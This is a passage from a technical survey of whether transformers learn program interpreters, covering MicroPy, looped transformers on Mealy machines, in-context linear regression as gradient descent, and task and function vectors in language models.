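This system meets the definition of an interpreter, with its programs stored as learned data. But people chose the boundary between core and programs, and the training examples listed every call each program should make. The new program also relied on the existing sorting program for most of the work. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a newer design of this type, in which a shared network updates a running state once for each symbol of a learned program.

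### MicroPy

An ordinary transformer has no separate program memory. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Ruize Xu and three colleagues tested whether one can still learn to interpret programs in its prompt. They designed a language, MicroPy, that can express any computation but has no built-in arithmetic. Its data consists of objects with attributes. A binary number is a chain of objects, each with a value (true or false) and a link to the next object, and addition is a procedure that moves along the chain.

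Every step in running a MicroPy program is either a retrieval or a rewrite. A retrieval looks something up in the context, such as the definition of a procedure, the value of a variable in the current call, or the latest value of an attribute. A rewrite replaces an expression with a simpler one. For example, IF(a, b, c) becomes b if a is true and c otherwise. There are only a few kinds of each, so a network that learns them all could in principle run any program that fits in its context.

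The record of a long run would soon fill that context, so Xu and colleagues used a method from *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025). The model writes one marker before a piece of work, a second before the answer and a third after the answer. When the third marker appears, a simple procedure outside the network deletes the markers and the work and keeps the answer. Pieces of work can contain other pieces, just as one function can call another.

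With this method, the context only has to be as long as the memory the computation needs at any one time, instead of growing with every step. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could use it to decide if logical formulas containing "for all" and "there exists" were true. With ten variables, the full record of the work reached 151,661 tokens, but erasing kept the context to at most 649. Accuracy was 100% with erasing and 73% with an ordinary chain of thought. Those models had a fixed procedure to learn for each kind of puzzle, whereas in MicroPy the procedure changes from one prompt to the next.

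### Running foo(bar(obj1))

Suppose foo and bar are two procedures that each return their input unchanged, and the model has to evaluate foo(bar(obj1)). Slightly simplified, its prompt contains these definitions:

```
foo  = lambda (x) Exp3
bar  = lambda (x) Exp4
Exp1 = bar(obj1)
Exp2 = foo(Exp1)
Exp3 = look up x
Exp4 = look up x
```

The run begins with Exp2 as the expression to evaluate:

| Action | Current expression afterward |
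| --- | --- |
| Retrieve the definition of Exp2 | foo(Exp1) |
| Start work on the input to foo | Exp1 |
| Retrieve the definition of Exp1 | bar(obj1) |
| Retrieve the definition of bar and record that x is obj1 | Exp4 |
| Retrieve the definition of Exp4 | look up x |
| Retrieve the value of x | obj1 |
| Erase the finished call to bar and keep its result | foo, with obj1 as its input |

The call to foo then proceeds in the same way and returns obj1. Some rows combine several predictions. For instance, the model retrieves the definition of bar and creates the record for x in separate steps. The input is named x in both procedures, so the model has to use the value from the current call.

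If bar instead returned the next object in a chain, only its definition would change. The model would have to follow the new definition with the same weights, as an interpreter does.

### Results on human-written programs

Xu and colleagues trained a standard ten-layer transformer with 59.5 million parameters. They generated random, meaningless programs, ran them with an ordinary MicroPy interpreter, and used single steps from those runs as training examples. Random programs rarely reach some situations, so a second generator chose an arrangement of unfinished calls and then built a program to produce it. Training used about 500 billion tokens and took about a week on eight GPUs.

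The test used six tasks with human-written procedures. Four copied, flipped, added or multiplied strings of bits. The fifth checked whether given values make a logical formula true, and the sixth searched for values that do. With inputs of various sizes, this came to 252 programs and 224,708 steps. The model got every token right. The longest run was a multiplication of 7,552 steps, while no randomly generated training program took more than 128 steps.

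Perfect accuracy matters in runs this long. If the model got 99.9% of steps right and its errors were independent, it would complete a run of 7,552 steps only about once in 1,900 attempts. Receiving the correct context before every step, as the LSTM did before every digit, raises the score of a model that occasionally makes mistakes. It can't inflate a perfect score, because a model that makes no mistakes produces the correct context itself.

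This is strong evidence that training can produce an interpreter for programs in the context. A network with one circuit per program would have had no circuit for the multiplication procedure. Six tasks are a small sample of possible programs, but each requires hundreds or thousands of correct steps in situations that did not occur exactly in the training programs.

The comparison between 7,552 and 128 steps makes the task sound somewhat harder than it was, because each step is a separate prediction and the longest context in the test was 2,197 tokens, well within the 4,096-token window used in training. Erasing finished work mostly avoids the need for length generalization, so a program that has to remember more than the window can hold would still fail.

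Xu and colleagues tested the model's behaviour but did not look for the mechanism inside it. A convincing swap test would replace the internal representation of a single retrieved definition, since editing the prompt proves little.

### What the MicroPy model depends on

The network is only part of the interpreter. It determines what the program does next, but an outside procedure applies each predicted change to the context, deletes finished work and calls the network again. In the SUBLEQ machine of Giannou and colleagues, by contrast, the network itself writes the updated state, and the outside loop only feeds that state back in.

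Every training example also gave the model the correct next step, which is far more help than a language model gets from ordinary text. Xu and colleagues report a single training run, so we don't know how reliably the method works. The fixed vocabulary limits how many different names a program can use.

Two experiments with less varied training data show how the learned rules can fail. In one, the model had to copy a list of 52 changes to attributes, longer than any such list in training. It replaced one object's name with another name but copied the rest correctly. In the other, no training program contained a procedure without inputs. When the model ran a program that called such a procedure, it made seven token errors in 3,544 steps, so it failed to run the program correctly. Both problems disappeared when the training data covered these cases.

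A hand-written interpreter would normally treat an empty list of inputs like any other list, but the transformer needed training examples of empty lists. Its rules were therefore narrower than the written rules of MicroPy, at least until training on those examples made them general. One might expect this kind of failure from an interpreter built out of many learned rules, like the adders in language models.

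### Training on outputs without the programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) also generated random programs. These were written in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions, and ran for up to 1,000 steps. The networks had to predict each symbol of a program's output from the symbols before it, without being given the program.

The best possible predictor for such data averages over all the programs that might have produced it:

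ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

Here ν(*x*) is the probability that program ν produces the output *x*, and w_ν is the program's weight before any output appears, which is larger for shorter programs. As the output gets longer, programs that predict it poorly lose influence. With every computable source included, this is Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly.

A network that came close to this ideal would have to do something like infer a program and run it, so the program would be in its activations. But a network can also predict a great deal by recognizing patterns. If the output so far is 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, then 1 is a good guess whatever the program was.

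The results leave both possibilities open. Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks did better than a loose benchmark computed from the programs themselves, but they did worse when the program was longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the trained transformers on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and found only a small gain in accuracy. On two simpler kinds of data, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024.

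A good average score would not settle the matter either. Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor can have one and still do terribly on particular programs. Suppose a particular opening has a probability of one in a million. If a predictor guessed the next 10,000 binary symbols at random after that opening, its expected loss over all the data would rise by at most 0.01 bits, but it would do terribly on any program that always produces that opening. In general, an average shortfall of η bits can allow an extra error of up to about η/w on a program with weight *w*. This is a reason to deliberately generate rare situations in training, as Xu and colleagues did, and to test on chosen programs as well as random ones.

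### Turing Programs

A transformer that writes out its steps can also end up without an interpreter. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out every step of an algorithm. Each step copies the previous state with a few small changes, like the tape of a Turing machine after one move. Models trained to multiply numbers of up to 50 digits by a one-digit number were 97.1% accurate on 100-digit numbers.

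Hou and colleagues also generated ten random Turing machines and trained a separate model on each. The models predicted a single move almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than any in training. But each model had learned its machine's rule table in its weights and could not be given another, so by the definition used here it is a fixed circuit, like the bracket-checking network that Bates built by hand. The experiment also tested only one move at a time, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a longer run.

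### A looped transformer that reads a rule table

In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, the rule table is in the prompt. Their programs are Mealy machines, which have a few states and a table that gives the next state and an output symbol for every combination of state and input:

*q*ₖ = δ(*q*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ), *y*ₖ = λ(*q*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

Here *q*ₖ is the state after input *a*ₖ, and *y*ₖ is the output. The prompt lists the whole table, with randomly chosen names and shuffled rows, followed by the inputs. A block of two transformer layers then runs 32 times for a sequence of 32 inputs.

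Some models received a training signal only for the last state and output. After 32 loops, the three models in the main comparison got both right on every test sequence. The models could not, in general, have memorized the machines, because the largest machines have eight states and four input symbols. Their tables have 32 entries with 16 possible values each, which allows 2^128 tables. Zhou and colleagues also discarded machines with redundant states, so two tables that differ in more than the names of their states compute different functions. This is not true of instruction lists for the toy machine that adds, doubles and negates.

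In these networks, the answer for the first input appears after the first loop, the answer for the second input after the second loop, and so on. This suggests that they track the state step by step, unlike the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found transformers often learn for processing automata.

A swap test confirmed that the networks use these intermediate states. Zhou and colleagues paired runs that had the same table and the same later inputs but different states after the eighth input. After loop 8, they copied the vector at the eighth input's position from one run into the other. In 237 pairs, this swap should have changed what followed. In each of ten models, the altered run in all 237 pairs then matched the other run's states and outputs exactly for the remaining 24 inputs.

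So training can produce an interpreter that works step by step inside the network without writing out the steps. The language is very small, though, and the swap replaced the running state, not an entry in the table. The models also received indirect help with the hidden steps, because training began with short sequences and gradually lengthened them, and the answer to a short sequence is an intermediate answer in a longer one.

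### Answers that fade

The learned machine stores its results less reliably than the hand-built SUBLEQ machine, which can keep looping after it finishes a program without losing the result. When Zhou and colleagues ran their networks for more loops than in training, accuracy fell from 100% at loop 32 to 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64.

Taking the training signal from one randomly chosen position in each sequence, instead of always the last, largely fixed this. Accuracy at loop 64 was 99.8%. The model now had to keep an answer from an early position until the end of the run, because the training signal might come from that position.

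Even these models had to keep updating an intermediate result after it first appeared. When Zhou and colleagues held each position's vector fixed from the loop at which its answer became readable, accuracy dropped from 100% to 4.1%. Waiting two more loops before fixing each vector restored it to 99.8%. Similarly, a published maze-solving network solved none of 32 mazes when each pixel was held fixed as soon as its answer appeared, but all 32 when each pixel was fixed four iterations later.

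The answers were correct when they first appeared, so the later positions must depend on something else in the vectors that is still changing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it could be information about timing or order, since the network's only other signal for each input's position comes from the limits on what attention can see. Reading a correct value from a vector therefore doesn't establish that the next step can use that vector yet.

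### Selecting an operation

An interpreter also has to make the same weights perform different operations. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, studied this in looped transformers that follow arrows on a graph. The prompt lists where each arrow leads, and the model has to find the node eight arrows from the start. One of their models had to do this in six loops, so it could not follow just one arrow in every loop. Its progress from loop to loop was irregular.

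Wu and colleagues froze this model and trained a small linear map to adjust the vectors that enter one additional loop:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = F(J(*h*ₜ))

F is the frozen transformer block, and J is the map. One version of J, meant to make F follow one more arrow, succeeded on 99.6% of new graphs. Another, meant to make F follow two more, succeeded on 98.2%. Without J, the model moved one arrow further in 48.2% of cases. J adjusts each token's vector separately, so it cannot look up the arrows itself and F has to do it.

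Much of the selection happens through attention. Wu and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention patterns in a one-arrow run with those from a two-arrow run, without changing the information that attention could copy. The share of two-arrow answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, averaged over three models. The reverse swap raised the share of one-arrow answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. They saw a similar effect in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model they had trained further on sentences describing who passes a letter to whom.

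The entering state therefore acts somewhat like an instruction, but the network cannot reliably run a list of them. Applying the one-arrow map twice gave the right node 93.6% of the time, but applying it three times did so only 56.3% of the time. After eight steps that mixed the two maps, accuracy was 10.1%. Moreover, the researchers added the maps, and the model did not read its instructions from the prompt.

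The available operations also depended on the original training. Models trained to follow one arrow per loop could be made to follow one more arrow every time, but two more only 13.2% of the time. Models trained only on the final answer could be made to follow one more arrow 66.5% of the time and two more 50.5% of the time. J seems to select from operations the network has already learned and is much less able to create new ones.

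### Interpreters that nobody trained for

The MicroPy model and the Mealy machine models became interpreters because researchers gave them programs, trained them to run those programs, and varied the programs so much that memorizing them was impractical. A language model's training is much less focused on running programs. Some of its text contains code followed by the correct output, and an interpreter would help predict that output, but so would memorized examples or a guess based on a function's name.

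Unwritten steps may make an interpreter harder to learn. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) proved that a looped transformer can replace many written steps with hidden ones, but they conjecture that a model might not learn those steps well from next-token prediction, which never rewards them directly. The Mealy machine models did learn hidden steps, but the shorter sequences helped them. Ordinary text also contains programs of many lengths, though not in such a carefully arranged order.

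Xu and colleagues tested a general language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on MicroPy. They gave it the language's source code and asked it to predict 996 steps from the test programs. It predicted 72.6% of them exactly, but it had access to tools and got its answers by writing and running its own MicroPy interpreter in Python. The errors came from places where this interpreter departed from MicroPy's actual rules, especially in how changes to attributes accumulate.

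The figure therefore measures how well Opus 4.7 reconstructs an interpreter from source code. It doesn't measure how well the model can run code without tools, and it isn't evidence that the model can't. A better test would describe an invented language in the prompt, withhold tools, and compare accuracy on programs that compute different things. If the model passed, researchers could apply the swap test to a single instruction.

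## Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

The MicroPy model ran programs that its prompt spelled out, but people often give a language model only examples. After "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model can continue with "dog", although the prompt never mentions translation. Performing a task this way, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

The French example can't show whether the model learned a task from the prompt or recognized one it already knew. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, chose a task that separates these possibilities, linear regression. Each input *x* is a list of numbers, and each output is

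y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

The coefficients *w* stay the same within a prompt but differ between prompts. The model reads several pairs of inputs and outputs, then has to predict the output for a new input, called the query. When each input is a single number, this amounts to finding the slope of a line through the origin.

### New coefficients in every prompt

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design only on such prompts. Every input had 20 numbers, and every prompt had new random coefficients. They compared the model with least squares, the standard method, which picks the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, least squares needs only 20 examples to find all 20 coefficients exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error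 of 1.

Memorization cannot explain this. The model saw about 32 million lists of coefficients in training, but predicting with the best of them for each test prompt would still give an error of around 0.2. Another model trained on only 10,000 lists did about as well, although predicting with the best of those would give an error of around 0.5.

The learned method has a limited range. When Garg and colleagues tripled the coefficients, the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.028, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Neither change would affect least squares.

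### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent can also find the coefficients. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of it. For *N* examples, the error to reduce is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

A gradient step of size η changes the coefficients by

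Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If *w* starts at zero, the first term in the brackets vanishes, and the new coefficients are (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q is therefore

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head computes something very similar, a sum of values weighted by how well their keys match the query. Ordinary attention first converts the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention skips this conversion, so its output is Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q). With keys xᵢ, values yᵢ, query x_q and a scale of η/N, this is exactly the prediction above. (In von Oswald and colleagues' version the values are negative, and the output step flips the sign back.)

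Suppose the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 4, and the query is (1, 1). The coefficients that fit are (2, 4), so the right answer is 6. Each example's input has a match score of 1 with the query. With η = 1, the layer predicts ½(2 × 1 + 4 × 1) = 3, half the right answer. With η = 2, it predicts 6.

One step is enough here because the two inputs are perpendicular and equally long. If the second example is (1, 1) → 6 instead, the same coefficients still fit, but one step from zero gives η(4, 3), which does not equal (2, 4) for any η. Further steps can correct this, and additional layers can carry them out. Each layer subtracts from every yᵢ the part that its step accounts for, so the next layer works on the remaining error.

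Training finds this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its predictions were nearly identical to those of one gradient step with the best η, including on inputs outside the training range, where both got worse. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones derived by hand, which is stronger evidence than matching predictions.

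This setup made the task easier, though, because each token contained both an input and its output. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network performed one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer seems to have learned to copy each output next to its input, as the first half of an induction head does. That layer needed ordinary attention, since training failed with linear attention in both layers.

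### Better algorithms in deeper networks

Trained networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these networks closely matched a variant called GD++, which also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they are largest. This helps with overlapping inputs like (1, 0) and (1, 1). *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that trained transformers use a second-order method, which accounts for the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

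Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that the best description depends on the network's size. They trained ordinary transformers of different depths on inputs of eight numbers and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods:

| Layers | Closest method |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | one step of gradient descent, though the match was poor |
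| 2 to 4 | ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients |
| 8 or more | least squares |

When the examples contained noise, a large network's predictions matched ridge regression, and the best-fitting penalty grew with the noise, as Bayesian statistics recommends.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked inside networks trained on inputs of four numbers. They trained small separate networks, called probes, to read quantities from the activations. The probes could read the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the fitted coefficients from around layer 12. In the example with overlapping inputs, the sum would be (8, 6) and the coefficients would be (2, 4). A standard calculation would also produce the sum before the coefficients, but later layers might not use these quantities.

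Transformers can also choose between methods. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a transformer with suitable weights can test ridge penalties on validation data and select the one that predicts best. Such a transformer chooses based on the prompt, but only from a set of methods fixed in its weights.

Networks learn methods adapted to their training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, notes that a correction learned for one pattern of correlation among the inputs can be harmful under another. The failure on tripled inputs is probably a similar problem.

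### Recalling known tasks and solving new ones

A network trained on a small set of tasks could do well by recalling them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of coefficient lists in training and compared the resulting networks with two ideal predictors. One recalls the training lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. The other, ridge regression, fits new coefficients to the prompt.

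Suppose that training contained only the slopes 2 and 5, and the prompt gives 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. The true slope is 3, so an input of 3 should give 9. With the amount of noise that Raventós and colleagues used, the recalling predictor puts practically all its weight on the slope 2 and answers 6. Ridge regression estimates the slope as

(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 2.86

and answers about 8.6. The penalty of 0.25 pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

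Each input in the main experiments consisted of eight numbers. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the recalling predictor and did poorly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues identified a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made networks below the threshold more like the recalling predictor, but it made networks above it more like ridge regression, even though recall would have given them a lower training loss.

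The threshold therefore marks where further training stops shifting the network back towards recall. Networks can already be good at new tasks below it, as Garg and colleagues' model was when trained on 10,000 lists.

The threshold was lower in a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled each time the inputs doubled in length, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, growing much more slowly than the space of possible tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. This fits the argument that a general mechanism becomes worthwhile when there are enough tasks to store. Recalling 16,384 tasks requires 131,072 coefficients, while the mechanism for ridge regression stays the same size regardless of the number of tasks.

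*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turned this trade-off into a quantitative model. They assumed that training favours strategies that predict the data well but penalizes complex ones. With three adjustable numbers and no access to the weights, their model predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training on regression and two other kinds of task. It also explained why some networks learn the general method and later lose it. Recall is more complex, which puts it at a disadvantage early on, but its better fit to the training tasks counts for more as data accumulates. This takes longer when there are more tasks.

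Other work explains the change as a race between circuits. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer on an artificial task and found that memorization and generalization happen in largely independent sub-circuits. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that memorization slows down as the number of tasks increases, while the time a generalizing circuit takes to form stays about the same. It also found a second threshold, which probably arises because the residual stream has limited room for task vectors, internal vectors that each stand for one task. The race and trade-off accounts could both be right, since the first describes how training arrives at a strategy and the second describes which strategy it favors.

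The variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treated the possible tasks as points on a sphere and drew the training coefficients from only a cap of it. Transformers trained on small caps failed outside them, while those trained on caps with a polar angle above about 120° worked on the whole sphere. This threshold was about the same for inputs of different lengths.

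*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) reproduces the basic effect of task number in a theoretical model, where the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. Nobody can yet apply such numbers to language models because it is unclear, as Raventós and colleagues point out, how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

### Whether language models use gradient descent

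Some researchers proposed that in-context learning in language models is a hidden form of gradient descent, even though these models learn from general text rather than from prompts full of regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the regression results give little support to this claim. For example, more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the hand-derived weight matrices must be zero, but the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, are far less sparse.

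They also tested the claim directly on LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a batch of examples adds up their contributions, so their order doesn't affect the result. But when the model was given eight examples in a prompt, its predictions changed considerably with their order. Even variants of gradient descent that can depend on the order were much less sensitive to it than the model was.

In another test, Shen and colleagues gave the model up to eight examples in its prompt, then separately used the same examples to update its weights. They compared the ten most likely next tokens in each case. These matched less closely between the two methods than between runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Updating the weights also worked worse. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

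These results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a language model fits some small internal model by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues tried updating one matrix in a middle or late layer, but they could not search every part of the network. The coefficients in von Oswald and colleagues' construction are also not weights of the transformer. Sensitivity to order is not decisive either, because a language model processes each example without access to later ones, so even a sequence of gradient steps spread over several layers could depend on the order.

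### The context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revived the comparison with a result that applies to ordinary attention. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for a query without the context, and *a* + δ its output with the context. The MLP that follows begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix *W*. Adding the context has the same effect as leaving it out and changing *W* by

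ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ).

For example, let *W* be the single row (3, 5), and suppose the context changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The MLP's first step then gives 8 instead of 3. Removing the context and changing *W* to (8, 5) would also give 8.

The equation is exact, but it is little evidence of learning because it holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights. The network never computes ΔW. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding context tokens one at a time produces a series of changes that looks like gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way. It matters more that, in their experiments, the changes reduced the error on the task and pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning. However, those experiments used transformers trained on regression.

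Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the equation to every token position and to later layers with layer normalization. They too tested it on regression and left large models for later work. The 2025 results therefore do not resolve Shen and colleagues' objection, and it is still an open question whether language models use anything like gradient descent in context.

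The weight change is also a poor candidate for a program because it depends on the query, whereas a program should stay the same when its input changes. Dherin and colleagues found a single fixed change that approximates the context's effect for all queries, by fitting it to the exact changes for up to 100 of them. In a one-layer regression transformer, it also worked well on new queries. This fixed change is much closer to a stored program, but the researchers constructed it, and the network does not contain it.

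### How far this is an interpreter

The fitted coefficients are a better candidate. They are a short description of a function, the network builds them from the prompt, and one fixed mechanism could apply them to any query:

U(w, x) = w·x

Networks trained on enough tasks pass the test of new programs convincingly, because different coefficients always give a different function.

It is less clear that the coefficients exist as a separate object inside the network. The single attention layer multiplies each yᵢ by the dot product of xᵢ and the query x_q, then adds the results. This sum, Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), equals (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x_q, but the layer never computes the coefficient vector in brackets, so an experimenter has no vector to replace. In deeper networks, the probes suggest that such a vector exists, and a swap test could check whether the network uses it. If the experimenter replaced the internal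 vector (2, 4) with (5, −1), the prediction for the query (1, 1) should change from 6 to 4.

Even a successful swap would establish only a very limited interpreter. An adding circuit that receives 5 and 3 could also be described as running the program "add 5" on the input 3, but nobody would call a pocket calculator an interpreter for that reason. A list of coefficients can express more functions than a single number to add, but it cannot express a condition, a loop or a sequence of different operations. Regression networks are better described as fixed circuits for a learning algorithm, whose intermediate result works like a small program. They differ from the MicroPy case in that the network infers this program from examples.

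Garg and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the learned program can be more complex than a linear function. They trained a separate transformer on decision trees, which can express conditions. Each answer depends on four yes-or-no tests, and the outcome of one test determines which comes next. Each tree has 15 tests and 16 possible answers. After 100 examples, the transformer's error on new trees was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on. But Garg and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results don't show whether the transformer builds something like a tree and runs it or compares the query directly with the examples, as the single attention layer does.

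## How language models represent tasks and variables

Language models, which train on ordinary text, might also contain the parts of an interpreter. An interpreter has to look things up, represent the next operation, and store values where later steps can access them. Researchers have found candidates for each part, mostly in separate studies of different models.

### Lookup that ignores content

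The best-understood candidate is the induction head, which also did the lookup in the decompiled copying program. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability. Memorized phrases can't help with random tokens, so a head that does this has a rule that works for any content.

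Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning. Knockout experiments in small models supported this, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

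An induction head can't complete "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" by literal copying. The word "chien" has not appeared before, so the head has no earlier continuation of it to copy. Copying what followed the earlier arrows would give "house" or "cat", which are both wrong. The model has to represent somewhere that the task is translation.

### Capturing a task in one vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a single activation can carry much of this information. Their procedure runs the model twice. In the first run, the model reads some examples and a dummy query, such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →", and they save the activation at the last arrow in a layer partway through the model. In the second run, the prompt is only "corn →", and they replace the activation at its arrow with the saved one, called a task vector.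 The later layers then have no access to the examples, and the task vector contains nothing about corn.

Hendel and colleagues tried this with 18 simple tasks on models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the full prompt, compared with 10–20% without the vector. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to name the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalization task, the model capitalized 77% of the time.

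Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. They did this in four steps:

1. They averaged each head's output at the end of many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
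3. They picked the heads with the largest effect on average over all tasks. In GPT-J they used 10 heads out of 448.
4. For each task *t*, they added up the average outputs of the chosen heads, which gives the function vector

v_t = Σ ā_t(head)

To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks:

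| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures leave out queries that the model got wrong even with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restores.

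The effect also occurs in text that looks nothing like a list of examples. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-French vector it continues with "tous les jours".

A function vector seems to trigger a computation in the layers that follow it, rather than just making certain output words more likely. The vector for capital cities does favour words like "Moscow" and "Paris" when decoded directly. But when Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured almost exactly the same words to the same degree, it produced the right capital only 29% of the time, against 83% for the original. Function vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers.

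### Which heads matter

Induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors both tend to attend to earlier answers, which makes them easy to confuse. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored every head on induction and on carrying function vectors in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then compared the top 2% for each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. However, heads in one group usually scored fairly high on the other measure too.

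Experiments that removed heads without accounting for this correlation had overstated the importance of induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference between the two effects grew with model size.

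The earlier evidence for induction heads also used a different measure of in-context learning: how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on that measure in all but the smallest models. The two kinds of head may be related, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads early in training, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

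A small set of heads carries the vectors for dozens of tasks, so these tasks share the components that deliver the task description. But neither Hendel and colleagues nor Todd and colleagues traced how later layers use the vectors, so each task could still have its own circuit in those layers.

### What a single vector leaves out

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like one example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. This predicts a specific failure. Suppose the model works like the linear-attention networks that do regression, and learns a matrix *W* such that *y* = *Wx*. From a single example (*x*₁, *y*₁) it gets, up to scale,

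W = y₁x₁ᵀ

This matrix turns every input into a multiple of *y*₁. If a task has to work in both directions, so that *x* becomes *y* and *y* becomes *x*, then both outputs are multiples of *y*₁, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice multiplies *x* by *c*² and must return *x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore perform only two two-way tasks, copying the input and flipping its sign.

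Switching the case of letters is a two-way task, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Dong and colleagues tested it on Llama-7B with ten examples:

| Task | Full prompt | Task vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower case to upper | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower | 100% | 99% |
| Whichever case the input is not | 100% | 55% |

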